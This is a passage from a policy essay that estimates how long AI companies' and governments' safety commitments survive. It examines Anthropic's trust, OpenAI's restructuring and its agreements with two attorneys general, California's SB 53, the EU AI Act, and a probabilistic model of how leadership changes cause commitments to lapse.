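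The trust has a board majority only when all its seats are filled. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. If a new chief executive had the same tie-breaking vote, one long vacancy could remove the main check on that person.

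### How Anthropic's trust can change

Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 as an experiment that shareholders could override. The trustees and the board would normally agree on changes, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained board seats.

The charter in force just before the listing had no such override. According to loops, turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Any way of overriding the trustees would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

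The listing changed the balance of power again. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Public investors cannot do so alone, which protects the trust from shareholders who want faster growth. But a chief executive with the support of the founders and employees could overrule it.

The trust should gain power as the founders leave. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, the founders' share disappears once most of them are gone. The directors then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. Even a buyer who could elect every director would need two yearly elections to replace most of them. If the trust's share also disappeared, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions.

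To illustrate how gradual the handover could be, suppose that each founder has a 5% chance (an invented rate) of leaving in any year, independently of the others, and that the founders' share lasts while at least four of the seven remain.

| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One particular chief executive is still in office | 77% | 60% |
| At least four of the seven founders remain | 95% | 71% |

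Because each founder is equally likely to leave, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a three in seven (43%) chance of being among the first three to go. The trust and the remaining founders would then supervise his successor together. Otherwise the founders would lose control before he left or when he did, and the trust would supervise his successor without their special share. This assumes that founders leave independently, which is doubtful. Most of the seven left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic together. Another dispute like the one that led them to leave could end the founders' control within weeks.

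It is unclear whether the trustees would use their power to defend safety pledges. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Both have experience running large organisations, but neither made his career in AI.

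### Companies that foundations own

Anthropic's trust is too new to have a record, but foundations have controlled companies in Denmark for more than a century. They control Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, among others. A foundation has no owners. Its board must follow the purpose its founder wrote, and a public authority supervises it.

Steen Thomsen and colleagues reported in 2018 that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. Roughly 60% survived for 40 years, compared with about 10% of companies with other owners, which works out to average losses of about 1.3% and 5.6% a year.

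Some of the gap probably exists because founders rarely give a failing business to a foundation, so these companies were often large and profitable at the start. The figures also measure company survival, which is easier than keeping a particular promise. A foundation that needs the company's dividends may prefer to drop an expensive pledge.

A stable owner can also make sudden changes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about 77% of the votes at Novo Nordisk. In May 2025, after the share price had fallen by more than half, the company announced that its chief executive would leave. That October, after a disagreement with the foundation, the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave too. Foundation ownership kept the same owner and purpose in place but gave the directors little protection.

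### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

A special board without control over money or hiring is much weaker, as the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's found. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed that an independent board would have lasting responsibility for its social mission. The board chose most of its own members, as Anthropic's trustees do, but Unilever controlled the finances and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

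The arrangement worked without a major public dispute for about two decades, including Paul Polman's ten years as Unilever's chief executive. In July 2021, under Alan Jope, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. A year later Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which continued the sales. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled that December.

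The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of stopping the company from speaking publicly about the war in Gaza. The board later alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, over the brand's activism. Unilever denied wrongdoing. In December 2025 Unilever split off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which brought in new rules for the independent board, including a nine-year limit on service. As a result, the board lost its chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had led the lawsuits.

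The Ben & Jerry's merger agreement bound every later Unilever chief executive and then the new owner. But the board could neither dismiss executives nor spend money without Unilever, so it could only sue, and the lawsuit took longer than the decisions it challenged. The new owner eventually changed who could sit on the board. Anthropic's trustees can replace a majority of the directors without going to court, unless the founders and employees overrule them.

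### What OpenAI's nonprofit failed to hold

OpenAI's first structure gave its directors much more formal power than the Ben & Jerry's board had. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a business arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the business. The structure capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money in the first round, and any profit above the caps would belong to the nonprofit.

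On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also held shares they expected to sell soon at a high price. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

The board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not run the company without its staff and investors. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, so the case does not show how employees would react if a board removed a leader for breaking a safety promise. At Anthropic, employees have a formal vote and can also walk out, so a similar revolt could defeat the trust under the company's own rules.

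The dispute set off OpenAI's restructuring effort, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In May 2025, after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. But the restructuring still removed the limits on investors' returns. When it closed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of a new public benefit corporation instead.

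When OpenAI restructured, it kept one founding promise, nonprofit control, and dropped another, the limit on profit. Altman led the company throughout, so a new leader did not cause the change.

### The agreements with two attorneys general

The attorneys general had influence because OpenAI's business belonged to a charity, and state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that Attorney General Kathy Jennings would not object to the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records OpenAI's agreement with her counterpart, Rob Bonta. Their main terms were:

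- The foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the company.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
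- OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting the foundation's powers.

A new chief executive would inherit all of these terms. Under OpenAI's own policy, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If the company launched a model over the committee's objection, the attorneys general could go to court. OpenAI's board once redesigned the committee in four months, but the committee is now much harder to remove.

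OpenAI has kept at least some of the terms. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, a month before the one-year deadline, the foundation added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He attends the company's board meetings but has no vote there.

Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal partly counters his claim, although its result was not encouraging. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but says outsiders will find it hard to judge because OpenAI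 has to publish so little.

Summaries of the terms also disagree about whether only the foundation can remove directors. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes the foundation's authority to appoint and remove them as exclusive, while the campaign Not For Private Gain describes the right to remove them as non-exclusive. If the campaign is correct, other shareholders might be able to dismiss directors who sided with the foundation in a dispute, though they could not choose the replacements.

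Enforcement depends on the attorneys general as much as on OpenAI. Both attorneys general are elected, and their offices were on the ballot in November 2026. The terms bind OpenAI whoever holds the offices, but a later attorney general could take less interest, agree to loosen a term or decide not to sue. Attorneys general also have much less ground to demand such terms from companies that never belonged to a charity, such as Anthropic or xAI.

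### Contracts with governments

Any company can sign a contract with a government, and a new chief executive cannot cancel or rewrite it alone. For example, an AI company could promise to give a ministry's testers each new model a month before release, and accept a penalty if it does not. The testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US government are voluntary and do not go that far.

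A government contract makes it harder for a company's next leader to drop a promise, but the government's next leader can usually cancel the contract. In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, it was the customer that pressed to weaken a promise. A testing contract would also expire unless both sides renewed it.

### Laws that turn pledges into duties

A statute applies to a company no matter who runs it, and the company cannot repeal it. California's SB 53, the first US law aimed at the safety of the most advanced models, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

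Each of these companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. The company must also publish a safety report with each new model and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

If one of these companies promises in its framework to test models for biological risks, quietly stopping the tests under a new chief executive would break the law. The new leader can change the framework, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A large AI developer therefore cannot lawfully let its framework disappear, as many corporate climate targets did.

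SB 53 makes companies keep their frameworks or explain the changes, but it lets them decide how much to promise. A company can weaken its framework or leave its most demanding promises out of it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it removed the voluntary policy's promise to pause.

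The fine is small for the largest developers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Publicity and lawsuits are probably larger deterrents.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to resemble California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Both laws cover much the same companies, so repealing one would leave most of the duties in place.

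The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

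In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, so a new chief executive could withdraw, but the company would still have to comply with the Act and show the Commission how it was doing so by other means. This arrangement is stronger than the 2023 White House commitments, which were not backed by any law.

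### Laws move too

Lawmakers can also weaken or delay a law before it has much effect. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the amendment came into force on July 27, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for most of these systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

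The postponement took about eight months from proposal to law. Companies had argued that the technical standards they needed were not ready, and European governments worried about falling behind the United States and China. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay. As with the company pledges, competition and practical difficulty weakened the promise without a change of leader. The duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models stayed in force.

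The main threat to state AI laws in the United States comes from the federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. California and New York still passed their laws, and California's SB 53 became law less than three months after the Senate vote.

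President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and other agencies to look for ways to withhold federal money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many state laws with a national standard.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A court would have to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, which could take years. The order is also one of the easiest actions for a later president to revoke, so the campaign against the state laws could end in January 2029 while the laws remain in force.

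Congress could displace the duties in California and New York with a single law, even if both states wanted to keep them. If the federal standard were weaker, a new chief executive could stop publishing a safety framework without breaking any promise that a court would enforce. If it were as strict as the state laws, it would protect the duties better than those laws do now, since a later president would need Congress to repeal it.

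Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, leaves office in January 2027 because of term limits. The law will stay in force without renewal, and his successor cannot repeal it without the legislature. However, the new governor will appoint the head of the emergency services office that receives AI companies' incident reports, and could leave that office with too few staff to read them.

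## Estimating how long a given AI agreement would last

Laws, trusts and notice periods help a commitment through ordinary years, changes of leader, or both. A simple model treats these two risks separately. Let h be the yearly loss rate while the same leaders stay in office, and d the chance that one succession ends the commitment. The chance that it survives t years and n successions is then

S = (1 − h)^t × (1 − d)^n

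Suppose a commitment has to last ten years and two successions. If it has a 5% chance of ending each year (h) and a further 30% chance of ending at each succession (d), its chance of lasting is 0.95^10 × 0.7^2, which is 0.60 × 0.49, or about 29%. If h is 1% and d is 5%, the chance is about 82%. These inputs are only illustrations, but the gap between the results shows how heavily the estimate depends on them.

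### Choosing the inputs

Nyarko's data on US agreements give an upper bound on d for routine subjects. From 1982 to 2012, through four changes of president, a typical executive agreement had a 50% chance of surviving, and a comparable treaty had an 85% chance. If changes of president had caused every agreement that ended to end, d would be 1 − 0.5^(1/4), or about 16%, for executive agreements and about 4% for treaties. The true values are probably lower, because some agreements would have ended under any president.

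Contested agreements need a higher d. New leaders inherited the ABM, INF or New START treaty 14 times, and the treaty ended in three of those cases, which gives a d of 21%. The value should also be higher when a new leader relies on different supporters than the previous leader did, especially in a non-democracy.

Most published loss rates mix years with and without a succession, so using such a rate as h and then adding d would count some losses twice. If 1% of executive agreements ended in each ordinary year, a d of about 9% would be enough to explain the 50% that Nyarko found.

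### How long leaders stay

The number of successions an agreement faces depends on how long leaders usually stay in power. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, identifies who actually held power in each of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. Leaders stayed an average of 1,523 days, or about 4.2 years, but the median was only 729 days, or about 2 years. The average is higher because a few leaders stayed much longer, including the longest-serving 5%, who stayed more than 16 years.

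An average tenure of 4.2 years means about 24 departures for every 100 years in office. The national leaders represented at Bletchley left more slowly, at about 16.5% a year. One reason is that a summit is more likely to fall during a long tenure than a short one. If a caretaker governs for two months and the next president for eight years, a summit on a random date in that period will almost certainly fall during the president's tenure.

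Chief executives of large companies leave about half as often as the leaders in Archigos. The CEO advisory firm Feigen Advisors counted an average of 28 new chief executives a year over a decade at the 250 largest companies in the S&P 500, or about 11%. In Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies*, 411 of more than 3,600 companies worldwide changed chief executive in 2025, also about 11%. The rate was 14% for technology, media and telecommunications companies in Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026).

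Founders run five of the six companies that signed the White House Accord and may not leave at the average rate. Coates and Kraakman found in *CEO Tenure, Performance and Turnover in S&P 500 Companies* that chief executives with large personal shareholdings have a different pattern of tenure from those with small ones.

Extra votes seem to protect founders less than critics of founder control assume. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) covers venture-backed US companies that went public between 2002 and 2020. At companies that gave insiders extra votes, 10.1% of chief executives left each year, compared with 13.8% at the others. Most of the gap came from acquisitions. Excluding acquisitions, the rates were 7.0% and 7.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The two founders of the ride-hailing company Lyft held about 48% of the votes after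 it went public in 2019, yet the founder who was chief executive stepped down four years later.

Company performance affected the chance of a CEO change much more than votes did. The chance was about 4% to 5% in the year after a company's shares far outperformed its industry, and 18% to 19% after they far underperformed it. But success may now protect CEOs less. According to The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025), the succession rate among S&P 500 companies outside the worst-performing quarter rose from 7% in 2024 to 12% in 2025.

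If the chief executives of six companies each have an 11% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all six stay for four years is 0.89^(6×4), or 6%, so the chance that at least one leaves is 94%.

| Yearly chance of leaving | Source of the rate | At least one of six changes within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Companies with extra insider votes, after very strong returns | 62% |
| 7% | The same kind of company in all years, without acquisitions | 82% |
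| 11% | Large listed companies | 94% |
| 14% | US technology, media and telecommunications companies in 2025 | 97% |

Even at the lowest rate, a change at one of the six by the end of 2030 is more likely than not.

### Agreements with many members

If a new chief executive leaves an agreement, whether it continues for the others depends on how many members it needs, and which ones. Suppose each of six members independently has a 90% chance of staying. If the agreement fails when any member leaves, its chance of surviving is 0.9^6, or 53%. If it needs only the two largest members, the chance is 0.9^2, or 81%. If it needs any four members, the chance is 98%.

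If any departure would end the agreement, each of the six members would need about a 97% chance of staying for the agreement to have an 81% chance of lasting. Negotiators may find it easier to design an agreement that survives a departure than to make every member that reliable. An agreement among AI companies could, for instance, provide for audits of the remaining members to continue and let a company that left rejoin.

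Which companies stop complying matters as well as how many. The model developers would lose little by continuing their audits if Nvidia stopped its own, but if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped, the other would have a competitor with lower safety costs.

### Three worked cases

The table applies the model to the White House Accord, to the understanding on military AI that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen, and to an imagined treaty. Survival means survival in practice. The inputs are judgments informed by past rates, and the brackets give the plausible range for each. Each survival range runs from the result with the least favourable inputs to the result with the most favourable.

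| | White House Accord at one company, to the end of 2030 | US–China statement, to the end of 2030 | Senate-approved treaty with inspections, to the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| US successions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of a Chinese succession | Not relevant | 19% | 37% |
| Yearly loss rate (h) | 12% (5–25%) | 10% (5–25%) | 3% (1–6%) |
| Chance that a succession ends it (d) | 30% (10–50%) | 40% (20–60%) | 15% (5–30%) |
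| **Chance of survival** | **42% (16–73%)** | **36% (11–63%)** | **52% (25–81%)** |
| Range if only h varies | 22–57% | 18–45% | 39–62% |
| Range if only d varies | 30–54% | 23–51% | 33–67% |

A company keeps the White House Accord in practice if, at the end of 2030, an outside auditor still tests its safety controls and reports to its directors. The range for h is well below 45% a year, the rate at which the leading companies weakened their safety policies, because promises to test and report have lasted better than promises to pause.

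The 12% includes about two points for changes of chief executive, based on a 7% chance of a change each year multiplied by a 30% chance that the new one drops the audits. Without those two points, the result would rise only from 42% to 46%. Trump's departure in January 2029 matters more because it affects all six companies at once.

The 42% applies to one company. Suppose that a new president's indifference would end the audits at every company, and that the companies otherwise decide independently. The same inputs then give very different answers for the whole group:

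| What counts as survival | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least one company keeps its audits | 70% |
| At least four companies do | 38% |
| The two largest model developers both do | 25% |
| All six do | 3% |

In 2030, some companies could still be following the Accord even if it had failed as a common standard. The text will probably survive because nobody has to renew it. The estimate depends most on the yearly loss rate, so the audits that companies complete in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence of the Accord's prospects than guesses about the next president.

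The Shenzhen understanding between the US and China survives in practice if the two governments still discuss it or publicly reaffirm it. It is so vague that either government could stop acting on it without openly breaking it.

Disputes over trade or Taiwan could interrupt the new US-China AI safety channel in any year. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that at their September summit the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. A signed text like that would probably be harder for a new president to overlook than a cabinet member's remarks.

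Research on past crises gives a reason to set d high. Goemans and colleagues re-examined 122 international crises between states that had confronted each other before. An earlier settlement made a challenger more willing to compromise, but only if the two leaders had already dealt with each other. The effect did not carry over to two new leaders. This comparison is tentative because there were only about 27 crises in which neither leader had taken part in an earlier one. It suggests the understanding would be safer with Xi and a new US president than with two newcomers.

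The two inputs affect the result about equally here. Including a possible Chinese succession, at an invented 5% chance a year, lowers the result by only about three percentage points over four years.

The model assumes that a commitment never resumes once it ends. The promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima may be a counterexample, since talks lapsed and a similar promise followed under Trump. If a lapsed understanding had a 30% chance of being revived by the end of 2030, the chance that one would be in effect then would rise from 36% to about 55%. For informal promises between governments, the chance of revival can matter as much as the rate at which they lapse.

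**A treaty with inspections.** No such treaty exists, so the example assumes that one like the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes effect at the start of 2028, with Senate approval, and that the president elected that November serves one term. The 3% yearly loss rate is close to the rate at which states violated military alliances. It is much higher than Nyarko's 0.5% for treaties because the AI treaty would restrict something both governments badly want. The value of d ranges from just above Nyarko's ceiling for ordinary treaties to somewhat above the 21% for the nuclear treaties.

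Inspections should help an agreement last by exposing cheating early, but no study gives a figure for that effect, and monitoring made no measurable difference to how long cartels lasted. The estimate therefore does not add time for inspections.

The effect of a succession matters most here, because the 52% chance of survival is based on at least two successions. If the next president won a second term, which negotiators can't control, only the 2029 succession would fall within the period, and the chance of survival would rise to 61%.

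How long such a treaty needs to last depends on its purpose. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a verified US–China slowdown that would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Suppose the governments wanted an 80% chance that the treaty would last through ten years and two successions. If h were 1%, d could be no higher than about 6%. If h were 3%, they could not reach 80% even if successions did no harm, because 0.97^10 is about 74%.

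### Why past rates may mislead

AI may change as much in one year as the subject of an older treaty changed in several. Leaders abandon agreements partly because circumstances have changed, so a yearly rate of abandonment taken from slower fields could be too low for AI. Ignoring successions, if 3% of the remaining agreements end each year, 76 of every 100 are left after nine years. If each year of AI progress had the same effect as four ordinary years, only 33 would be left.

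The reward for leaving first may also grow over time. A company that pauses development might give up little in the first year but fall far behind by the seventh. If the annual loss rate were 3% for three years, 6% for the next three and 12% for the last three, about 52 of every 100 agreements would survive nine years.

Many of the rates are based on only a few cases. The 21% rate for the nuclear treaties, for example, has a standard 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 51%.

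Past averages also come largely from easy promises, including most of those in Nyarko's data, so the loss rate for a strict limit on AI training could be several times higher.

Bad conditions can also hit many members in the same year. A collapse in AI investment, for example, could force out several chief executives and make every company want to cut costs. Suppose there is an 80% chance of good conditions, in which each of six members has a 97.5% chance of staying, and a 20% chance of bad conditions, in which each has a 60% chance. Each member's average chance of staying is still 90%, as in the earlier example.

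| Rule | Members decide independently | Bad conditions hit all members together |
|---|---|---|
| Fails if any member leaves | 53% survive | 70% survive |
| Continues if four remain | 98% survive | 91% survive |

Shared shocks make the fragile agreement less likely to fail, because its members' departures overlap instead of falling in separate years. But they make the tolerant agreement fail more than four times as often. An agreement designed to survive the loss of one or two members therefore offers much less protection in an industry-wide crisis than a calculation that assumes members leave independently would suggest.

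### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts estimate whether governments will make an agreement, not how long it would last. In July 2025, before the US and China resumed talks on AI, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of a US–China treaty that controls or monitors AI development at 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040 (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024).

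Similar questions on the site produced quite different numbers. In January 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that the two countries would sign such a treaty by 2030. A version from August 2025 stood at 26%, but only two people had answered it. With so few forecasters, the differences are weak evidence that the outlook changed.

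Forecasts of this kind estimate whether a treaty will exist, and the survival model estimates whether it will then last. If a treaty had a 19% chance of existing by 2030 and a 52% chance of then lasting, the chance of both would be about 10%. This estimate is rough because the Metaculus treaty need not include inspections and might not have to last nine years.

Forecasters were more optimistic about an international agency. In December 2024, 69 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) gave a 50% chance, with a range of 20% to 65%, that an agency modeled on the UN's nuclear inspectors would exist before 2030.

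Foreign policy experts are more pessimistic about AI governance as a whole. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 of them what it would look like by 2035. More than 80% expected it to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up. The respondents saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement.

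Governments may also restrict AI without making an agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, in May and June 2026. The median answer in both groups was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

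Two days after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models. If a law took over the Accord's testing duties, the model of how long agreements last would count that as survival.
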